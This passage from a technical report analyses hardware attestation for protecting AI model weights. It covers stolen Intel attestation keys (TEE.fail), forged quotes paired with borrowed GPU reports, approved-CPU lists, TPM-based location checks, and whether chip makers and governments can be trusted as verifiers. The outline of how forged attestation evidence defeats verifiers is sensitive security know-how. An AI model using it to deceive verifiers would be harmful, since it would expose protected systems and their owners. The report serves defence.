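The secret for version 5 is the root secret hashed 250 times, and hashing it once more gives the secret for version 4. Hashes can't be reversed, so someone who breaks version 4 cannot calculate the secret for version 5. An update therefore restores trust in the chip, as long as the root secret stays hidden.

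Shen and Qin obtained the root itself on Milan chips, which gave them the keys for every version, including ones AMD has not released yet, and an update can't fix this. They reported the extraction in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on another flaw, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD had agreed to publish a notice about the other flaw. A company can avoid the risk by refusing quotes from Milan processors.

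### Lists of approved CPUs

A stolen key can still be traced to the processor it came from, because Intel's PCK certificate contains a unique identifier for that processor. A thief cannot change the identifier without invalidating Intel's signature. If the broker accepts only processors on an approved list, it will reject a key stolen from an unlisted one, such as a server in someone's garage. The broker needs the identifier for this check, so if it receives only a token and not the certificate, the verifier has to pass the identifier on.

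The list can stop a borrowed report without identifying the GPU. If the quote comes from a listed, uncompromised CPU, its measurements are reliable again, and so is the approved software's check of its own GPU. Apple's record of the Google hardware in Private Cloud Compute may serve a similar purpose.

Someone has to confirm where each processor is. In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the machines does so:

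1. The organisation extracts the identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. A verifier checks the quote as usual, then checks that the identifier in the quote's certificate matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

The organisation can revoke its certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for Intel or AMD. In tests by Sakurai, who works for the tool's developer, Acompany, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for a TDX quote. The design assumes that nobody tampered with the machine before it arrived and that the organisation guards it well.

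Several other schemes also vouch for where a machine is or who runs it:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD only, and intended for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only, and owners have to opt in |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs the machine | A prototype |
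| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | People have to inspect each machine |

The Ritual engineer wrote that Intel had not yet released the tools for its ownership endorsements. According to Sakurai, Intel's attestation software included them by September 2026.

Proof of Cloud grew quickly after TEE.fail, when four blockchain projects, including Secret and NEAR, announced plans to work on it together. Its members record which processors are in which locations, and a majority must approve each addition. The Ritual engineer found that only the first of three planned levels was operating. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The planned public register had no interface yet for looking up machines. The scheme is most useful when a hosting company can't or won't vouch for its own servers.

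Customers of large clouds also need their provider's help to confirm where a VM is running. According to the same essay, Azure signs a certificate showing that a VM runs in Azure, but Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX machines. Google publishes its virtual firmware, so anyone can run it on their own server and produce the same firmware measurement. The engineer had heard that Google was working on a way to identify its machines.

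### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues propose a more elaborate check, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). DCEA is separate from the Proof of Cloud alliance, despite the title of their paper, but the alliance plans to use it for its second level. It adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the server's circuit board that records what the machine loads at startup and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, which makes the provider a second root of trust alongside Intel.

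In the simpler version, the customer rents a confidential VM and the provider runs a virtual TPM in software. The virtual TPM and the TDX quote both record how the VM started, so the verifier can compare them. The provider controls the virtual TPM and its certificates, so the customer relies on the provider's honesty.

The stronger version needs a whole rented server with a physical TPM, and tolerates a hostile hypervisor:

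1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM's program, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match the approved values. The physical TPM signs a digest of the public key.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, checks both chains of certificates and the hash, and confirms that the startup records agree.

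If a dishonest host runs the VM in its own building and forwards the TPM requests to an honest server in Google's data centre, the hash in the quote doesn't match because the honest server's virtual TPM has a different key. If the host modifies the hypervisor instead, the startup record changes and the signing key stops working.

Rezabek and colleagues also define an ideal TEE that can truthfully report that it is in the cloud. They prove mathematically that no outside observer could distinguish it from an ordinary TEE that uses DCEA, even if an attacker controls all the software on the host. The proof assumes that the provider does not tamper with its own hardware and that nobody can forge the chips' signatures.

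TEE.fail breaks the assumption about signatures. A thief with a stolen PCK could rent an uncompromised server from the provider, obtain genuine TPM evidence from it, and forge a TDX quote containing the hash of that server's virtual TPM key. The hash would match even though the quote and the TPM evidence came from different machines, much as a forged quote can be paired with a GPU report from another machine. To detect this, the verifier would also need a record of which CPU and TPM belong together, or a list of approved CPUs.

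The prototype ran on Google Cloud, and the researchers repeated each measurement 500 times:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Quote from a virtual TPM | 0.3 seconds |
| Quote from a physical TPM | 0.55 seconds |
| TDX attestation on a Google confidential VM | 0.05 seconds |
| TDX attestation on a local server | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparing the startup records | 0.2 seconds |

Rezabek and colleagues give a total of about 0.6 seconds, which fits the figures for the virtual TPM and Google's VM. The figures for the physical TPM and the local server add up to 1.85 seconds, although the two quotes can be generated at the same time. Either delay is acceptable for a check that happens once, before the broker releases a key.

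Sakurai objects that a TPM adds delay and introduces weaknesses of its own. Rezabek and colleagues' response to ownership schemes in general is that an approved machine can still run a modified hypervisor, which a list of CPUs would not reveal. A company worried only about stolen keys can use the list alone, but one that also wants evidence about the hypervisor needs DCEA's stronger version too.

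That version is hard to obtain. Of the five cloud providers that Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google offered all the necessary parts, and providers would still have to issue suitable TPM certificates. DCEA also doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no counterpart to TDX's runtime registers. The TPM evidence doesn't cover the GPU, so the company's software in the VM would still have to check the H100.

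## Can chip makers be trusted to verify their own products?

The attacks on attestation keys came from outsiders, who had to steal a key or tamper with hardware. A chip maker could forge evidence far more easily, because it issues the keys. It also publishes the data that verifiers use to judge its chips, and Intel and NVIDIA run verifiers themselves.

### Six jobs a chip maker can hold

A maker can do any of these jobs badly by mistake, dishonestly, or because a government forces it to.

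| Job | What the maker could do wrong | Would anyone notice? | Who else could do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip and its firmware | Leave a flaw or a hidden way in, or make the chip report false measurements | Researchers find some flaws. A deliberate change in the silicon could stay hidden for years. | Nobody, for a chip already on sale. Outsiders can review the design if the maker lets them. |
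| Certifying keys | Certify a key that exists outside any chip, so that its holder can forge evidence | Probably not, because the certificate would look normal | Nobody fully. An owner or cloud provider can add a second certificate. |
| Publishing reference values | Approve malicious or faulty firmware, perhaps for one customer only | Only if customers compare the values they receive, or can rebuild the firmware | Anyone, if the source code is open. Otherwise only the maker. |
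| Revoking keys | Leave a stolen key valid, or cut off a customer by revoking good keys | Customers would notice a wrongful revocation at once, but might never notice a missing one | A relying party can keep its own list of keys to refuse |
| Rating security versions | Describe vulnerable firmware as up to date | Researchers can compare the rating with published flaws, but not with secret ones | The relying party or a security firm, for published flaws |
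| Running the verifier | Sign a false pass, leak evidence or refuse service | Yes, if someone kept the evidence and checks it again | Anyone with the certificates, reference values and revocation data |

A chip maker that certifies keys could help someone forge quotes with little risk of discovery. Intel could create a key pair on an ordinary computer, issue a PCK certificate for it and give the private key to someone else. That person could then forge quotes like those in TEE.fail, but without physical access to a server. A list of approved CPUs would not prevent this, because Intel writes the processor's identifier into the certificate and could copy one from the list.

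Intel and NVIDIA could also misuse revocation. Intel publishes its revocation lists, so any customer can see a change. NVIDIA answers each query separately, so it could tell one customer that a GPU's certificate is good and another that it is revoked. But NVIDIA signs its answers, so two customers who kept theirs could prove the contradiction.

Even an honest chip maker has to use judgement when it rates security versions. The server in the TEE.fail attack was rated "UpToDate" because Intel does not count physical attacks as flaws it has to fix. A customer with a different view of physical attacks can't rely on the rating alone.

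### What changes if someone else runs the verifier

The company could stop using Intel Trust Authority and run an open-source verifier on its own machine. Nobody at Intel could then sign a false pass, and a fault in Intel's service would no longer affect the result. But the new verifier would still rely on Intel's certificates, revocation lists and version ratings, and on NVIDIA's reference values and revocation answers. If Intel had certified a false key, the company's verifier would accept a forged quote just as Intel's would.

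Replacing the verifier therefore removes the maker from one of its six jobs. Cheating in that job is also the most likely to be caught, since anyone with the evidence can repeat the check.

Having chips from two makers doesn't solve the problem, because the makers don't check each other's work. Either could defeat the combined verdict alone:

- **Intel** could certify a false CPU key, whose holder could then pair a forged quote with a borrowed GPU report, as in the TEE.fail attack.
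- **NVIDIA** could certify a key for a fake GPU. If the operator attached that device to the company's genuine confidential VM, the approved software would accept its certificate and send it the weights.

NVIDIA would need the operator's help, while someone with a false Intel key could work from anywhere. In both cases the other maker could be honest, so adding a chip from another maker adds a company the customer has to trust.

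### How neutral is Intel's service?

Intel calls its attestation service a "neutral third-party verifier" and says it operates independently of cloud providers. On the service's product page and Microsoft marketplace listing, Intel makes the narrower claim that the service is independent of the infrastructure provider.

The narrower claim is fair because the cloud provider doesn't issue the verdict, whereas Microsoft and Google do when customers use their verifiers. Customers can also apply the same policy in several clouds.

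Intel is a third party to the contract between the customer and the cloud, but "neutral" suggests more than that. Intel makes the CPU that it judges, and it competes with AMD to sell such CPUs. In its Platform Security Report, Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77 percent more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. Such a count depends partly on how hard people looked for flaws and how readily each company disclosed them. But by advertising it, Intel uses its security record to win customers, and its verifier's judgements bear on that record.

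The service also does not treat all makers' chips alike. Its list of supported technologies includes TPMs, NVIDIA GPUs and Intel's own SGX and TDX, but no AMD technology. AMD runs no comparable online verifier, so its customers rely on a cloud provider's service or check the evidence themselves.

Intel lets customers audit its service through a feature called Faithful Verification. A customer can request a report on any token, with cryptographic evidence that the programs that produced the token ran in SGX enclaves. The report also shows that each enclave's measurement and signature matched the values Intel expected at the time.

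This audit would help if someone had broken into the servers that run Intel's service and replaced its code. It protects much less against Intel itself, because Intel makes the SGX hardware, certifies the keys behind the evidence and chooses the expected values. The audit would be stronger if outsiders could build the same programs from public source code and calculate the measurements themselves.

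In its introduction to NRAS, NVIDIA presents the service's link to the company's own reference value and revocation services as an advantage, and does not claim neutrality. NVIDIA handles all the attestation work for its GPUs except setting minimum driver and firmware versions, which it leaves to customers.

### Reasons to use a maker's verifier anyway

A chip maker knows its firmware better than anyone. Only NVIDIA can fully explain the 64 measurements in a GPU report, and Trustee recognised only some of them when Schambach and colleagues used it to check an H200. Deshpande and colleagues give this kind of specialist knowledge as one reason to divide the checking. They describe today's practice as a mix of verifiers from component makers, system assemblers and users.

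Supporters can also argue that the customer has to trust the maker's keys anyway. If Intel wanted to deceive a customer, it could certify a false key without running a verifier. This argument is largely right about a dishonest maker but less convincing about accidents and break-ins, because an online verifier is an extra system with its own bugs, staff and signing key. CENSUS found one such bug in Intel's service. An intruder who broke into only the verifier could issue false passes without access to the system that certifies processors.

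A small company may be better off with Intel's service than without it. If it can't maintain its own verifier, it might otherwise accept the cloud operator's word or skip some of the checks. Intel's service is free and at least separates the checking from the hosting.

### Conflict of interest and open-source verifiers

A chip maker has a reason to be lenient when it verifies its own products, because failing one can stop a customer's work and embarrass the maker. But Intel and NVIDIA do fail their own products in routine cases. Intel judges chips against new security updates before many clouds have installed them, and NVIDIA began rejecting pre-release drivers it had previously accepted.

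A chip maker is more tempted to pass its own flawed products when it can't fix the flaw. If Intel had rated every processor affected by TEE.fail as vulnerable, it would have given a failing result to three generations of its own server chips, with no update to offer.

Open-source verifiers let anyone read the rules for judging attestation evidence. NEAR AI's customers can use one to check the CPU quote, but independent checking is less common for the GPU. Cohere, NEAR AI and the standard version of Trustee all send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's own attestation service, NRAS.

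### Closed firmware and outside review

Outsiders can't tell from open verifier code whether the firmware it approves is safe. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, note that NVIDIA has published its kernel driver modules and attestation tools, but that most of the parts behind GPU confidential computing remain closed. To see what one channel between the VM and the GPU exposed, they had to intercept its messages and decode 1,588 types of command. They still couldn't examine the firmware inside the GPU.

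A maker can let outside experts see what it won't publish. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre equipment, created a framework for this in 2023 called S.A.F.E. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how it works from the reviewer's side:

1. The maker provides internal documents, board layouts and access to its engineers. The reviewer uses these to check the maker's list of likely threats, or writes one.
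2. The reviewer looks for vulnerabilities in the firmware. A broader review also covers how components interact, and the most demanding one covers physical attacks.
3. The maker receives a detailed report, fixes what it chooses to fix and asks for a retest.
4. If the maker asks for it, the reviewer produces a short public report for that product and firmware version.

These reviews can find flaws that matter for attestation. In one device, Kondziela and colleagues found an unclear boundary between the main system and a newly developed TEE, which could have let an attacker use one to attack the other. In another, they quickly showed that deliberately inducing electrical or similar faults could plausibly defeat the firmware checks at startup.

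However, the framework has no pass or fail grade, and the maker decides whether to publish anything. A missing report could mean that nobody reviewed the product, or that the maker disliked the result. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, keeps the full report confidential and provides a signed short version for publication. Customers therefore learn that experts looked at the firmware and may learn of open issues, but they can't repeat the review.

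AMD said in the Open Compute Project's launch announcement for S.A.F.E. that it was taking part. According to Microsoft, AMD prototyped a short public report for its MI300X GPU. A company that wants to use S.A.F.E. in its policy should look for a published report on its exact chip and firmware version, since a review of one release gives little assurance about code added in the next.

The H100 has also passed a different kind of outside test. Corsec, NVIDIA's partner in the process, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the GPU met Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The validation is evidence that the GPU's cryptography follows the standard, but it doesn't cover whether NVIDIA publishes honest reference values or certifies only real GPUs.

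### Open roots of trust

A chip's attestation evidence depends on its root of trust, which customers can't examine if the design is secret. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. Anyone can read its hardware design and firmware, and Microsoft reports that it has gone through an outside security review.

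Caliptra doesn't help with the H100. In the startup sequence that Gu and colleagues pieced together, the first firmware runs on NVIDIA's own security processor. Some boards also have a separate Microchip controller that checks this firmware before it runs. This second check helps if NVIDIA's own check has a bug. But both checks presumably rely on NVIDIA's signature, so neither would stop harmful firmware that NVIDIA had signed.

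Even with Caliptra in the chip, the customer has to trust that the factory built the published design and added nothing else. The maker would still certify the chip's keys and write most of the other firmware. Caliptra therefore reduces the trust needed in one part of the design job but changes nothing else in the table.

### Public logs, and verifiers that must agree

A maker under pressure might approve harmful firmware for a single target. For example, NVIDIA could serve one customer a signed manifest that nobody else sees. A public log would make this much harder. The maker would have to enter each manifest in an append-only record, and verifiers would reject any manifest without proof of an entry. Researchers could then watch the log for values that match no known release.

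The log would not show whether the firmware behind a value is safe. To judge that, outsiders need the source code and a way to reproduce the build, or at least a review they trust. But a maker that cheated would have to leave a public entry that anyone could later find.

Some AI services already keep logs of this kind for their own software. Cohere records its releases in one, and Apple has promised to publish all the software for its Private Cloud Compute. Neither Intel's nor NVIDIA's introduction to its attestation service mentions a public log of the maker's reference values. In the meantime, customers can save every manifest they receive and compare their copies with those of other customers.

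A single verifier is also a single point of failure. The company could instead require several verifiers to check the same evidence. The draft by Deshpande and colleagues doesn't provide this, because it still has only one verifier check each component.

If two verifiers must agree, an outage at either one interrupts service. If each is available 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, both are available 98.01 percent of the time, which leaves about 14 hours without service in a 30-day month. Accepting agreement between any two of three verifiers would reduce that to about 13 minutes, and an attacker would still have to compromise two verifiers to get a false pass.

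In practice, the three verifiers would not be independent, because they would all need NVIDIA's reference values and revocation answers. A fault at NVIDIA could stop all three, and a false manifest could fool them all. Requiring the verifiers to agree would therefore protect against a faulty or dishonest verifier but not a dishonest chip maker. NEAR AI has taken a small step toward multiple verifiers by adding Intel's tokens for the CPU. Apple's rule that two independent vendors must vouch for critical components goes further, because it covers where the evidence comes from as well as who checks it.

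### What happens if the service closes or gets it wrong

Intel has closed an attestation service before. On 2 April 2025, it shut down all versions of its older service for SGX, which used EPID, a signature scheme that hid which chip had signed. Intel explained that many products that used the service were no longer supported, and that newer ones worked only with a different scheme. It recommended switching to Intel Trust Authority or to software that lets customers verify the newer type of evidence themselves.

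Customers with recent processors could switch to the newer scheme. Those whose chips supported only the older one presumably had to replace the hardware to keep using Intel's attestation. A working chip can therefore lose its attestation when its maker stops supporting the scheme it relies on.

Intel Trust Authority is now free, with optional paid support. The service agreement that Intel (2025) published in June of that year leaves most of the risk with the customer:

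- Intel provides the service "AS IS" and doesn't guarantee accuracy or complete security.
- Each side's total liability is normally limited to $25,000, with exceptions that include breaches of confidentiality.
- Intel can end the agreement for any reason with prior written notice, and the agreement sets no minimum notice period.
- Intel can change the service or the terms without notice.

For a company whose model cost millions of dollars to train, $25,000 is almost no compensation. The agreement also rules out claims for lost profits and lost data. If a false verdict led to the theft of the weights, the company would bear nearly all of the loss.

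Intel's availability terms seem to have weakened since it launched the service. At launch, Intel advertised at least 99.95 percent uptime, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An earlier Intel agreement had sections on service levels, availability and remedies, although they didn't apply to trial customers. The 2025 agreement's sections on warranty, support and termination contain no uptime commitment. NVIDIA's target for paying customers is only 99 percent, but it comes with a stated remedy.

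Intel's agreement also limits outside scrutiny. Customers may not reverse engineer the service, except where the law protects that right, or run performance tests on it without Intel's written consent. Limits on benchmarking are common in software contracts, but they fit poorly with a service that exists so people don't have to take a provider's word.

Intel also points to its certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2025) covers the management system meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of Intel Trust Authority. It lists two California sites: Intel's headquarters in Santa Clara, for senior management and legal work, and a development lab in Folsom.

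The certificate is therefore evidence that Intel has organised procedures for running the service and that an outside auditor has examined them. It doesn't cover the design of the CPUs, the certification of their keys or the correctness of any verdict. The certificate was valid until 4 September 2026, so a customer who needs a current one should ask Intel for its successor.

If the company saves each quote, GPU report, certificate, manifest and revocation answer, another verifier can repeat the check later. This gives the company some protection if the original verifier shuts down or makes a mistake. It can't take back a key it has already released, but it can find out which servers received keys because of a wrong verdict.

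### Who owns the makers, and who can pressure them

The US government became a major shareholder in Intel in August 2025. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that the government received about 433 million shares at $20.47 each, in connection with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, puts the stake at 9.9 percent, plus warrants to buy more shares. When Intel announced the deal, it described the stake as passive, with no board seat.

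Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit describe how the deal came about. According to material prepared for Intel's directors, a Commerce Department lawyer said that rejecting the offer "will have consequences" and suggested they consider the value of having a friend in the administration. The board's minutes record that it found the terms unattractive, but it approved them within days. TechSpot notes that Intel's lawyers dispute the claim that the board had no say, arguing that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

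None of this concerned attestation keys, and a shareholding doesn't by itself give anyone access to them. The case matters because a government that can pressure a company into giving up a tenth of its shares on terms its board dislikes might also be able to get a single certificate from it. That would be a much smaller concession, and nobody outside would see it. But the government would also risk losing money, since its Intel shares were worth close to $25 billion in late November 2026 and part of that value depends on customers trusting Intel's chips.

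NVIDIA owns part of Intel too. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $5 billion in its old rival and to develop chips with it. Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026) reports that at the end of June 2026 NVIDIA held about 214.8 million Intel shares, roughly half as many as the government, worth $30 billion at the time. At the late November price of $57.40, that many shares would be worth about $12 billion.

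Intel and NVIDIA, whose chips the combined verdict covers, therefore have a financial tie. This changes little about the GPU result, because Intel never judged the GPU independently in the usual combined check. But a customer who hoped the two makers would check each other has one more reason to doubt that they will, because NVIDIA would lose money if Intel's reputation suffered.

NVIDIA may face similar pressure from Washington. Primack reports that President Trump has talked publicly about a government stake in the company, and that White House officials said the idea should be taken seriously. In November 2026, NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, reversing a decision it had made less than two weeks earlier. Mollman (2026) reports in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the board said it had received input from senior levels of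 the US government. The White House confirmed that Trump was involved.

### Backdoors, tracking and rival states

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors, and its chief security officer argued the following month that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

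Attestation can't settle this dispute. A GPU report can show that a chip runs firmware NVIDIA approved, but China was asking whether NVIDIA had approved something harmful. Outside review of the firmware and the chip's design would be better evidence, if China accepted the reviewer.

Since then, US lawmakers have moved closer to requiring a tracking feature. The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips provide a way to detect whether the chips have reached a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the government would have to require a detection mechanism within a year of enactment, and the mechanism could rely on software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as periodic audits. In November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include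 the bill in its annual defence legislation.

The toughest option would have a GPU answer signals that reveal its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a congressman said NVIDIA's representatives told him the company could meet the requirements. He said they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

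The law would require a chip maker to add location reporting, which would serve the maker's government and not the chip's owner. Reporting a location is different from letting someone read data or switch the chip off, but foreign customers would have to trust the maker to add nothing more.

This complicates any plan to use combined verdicts to check an AI agreement between rival states. Intel's hosted service is currently a poor fit for that purpose. Intel doesn't offer it to customers living in China, and its agreement bars users from uploading content in support of national security or foreign policy objectives. That ban could well cover attestation evidence for a treaty.

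Each state could run its own verifier, but Chinese inspectors would still rely on certificates and reference values from two American companies. They would have to trust that neither company had certified a false key for the US government, which is the kind of cheating outsiders are least able to detect. American inspectors would have the same problem if a Chinese company vouched for its own chip.

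A rival state might accept verdicts as evidence alongside joint review of the chips and visits to the data centres. Visits would need to be unannounced or at short notice, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment first. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the American bill for this reason. Attestation has a similar gap, because a verdict covers only the machines that the operator chooses to present.
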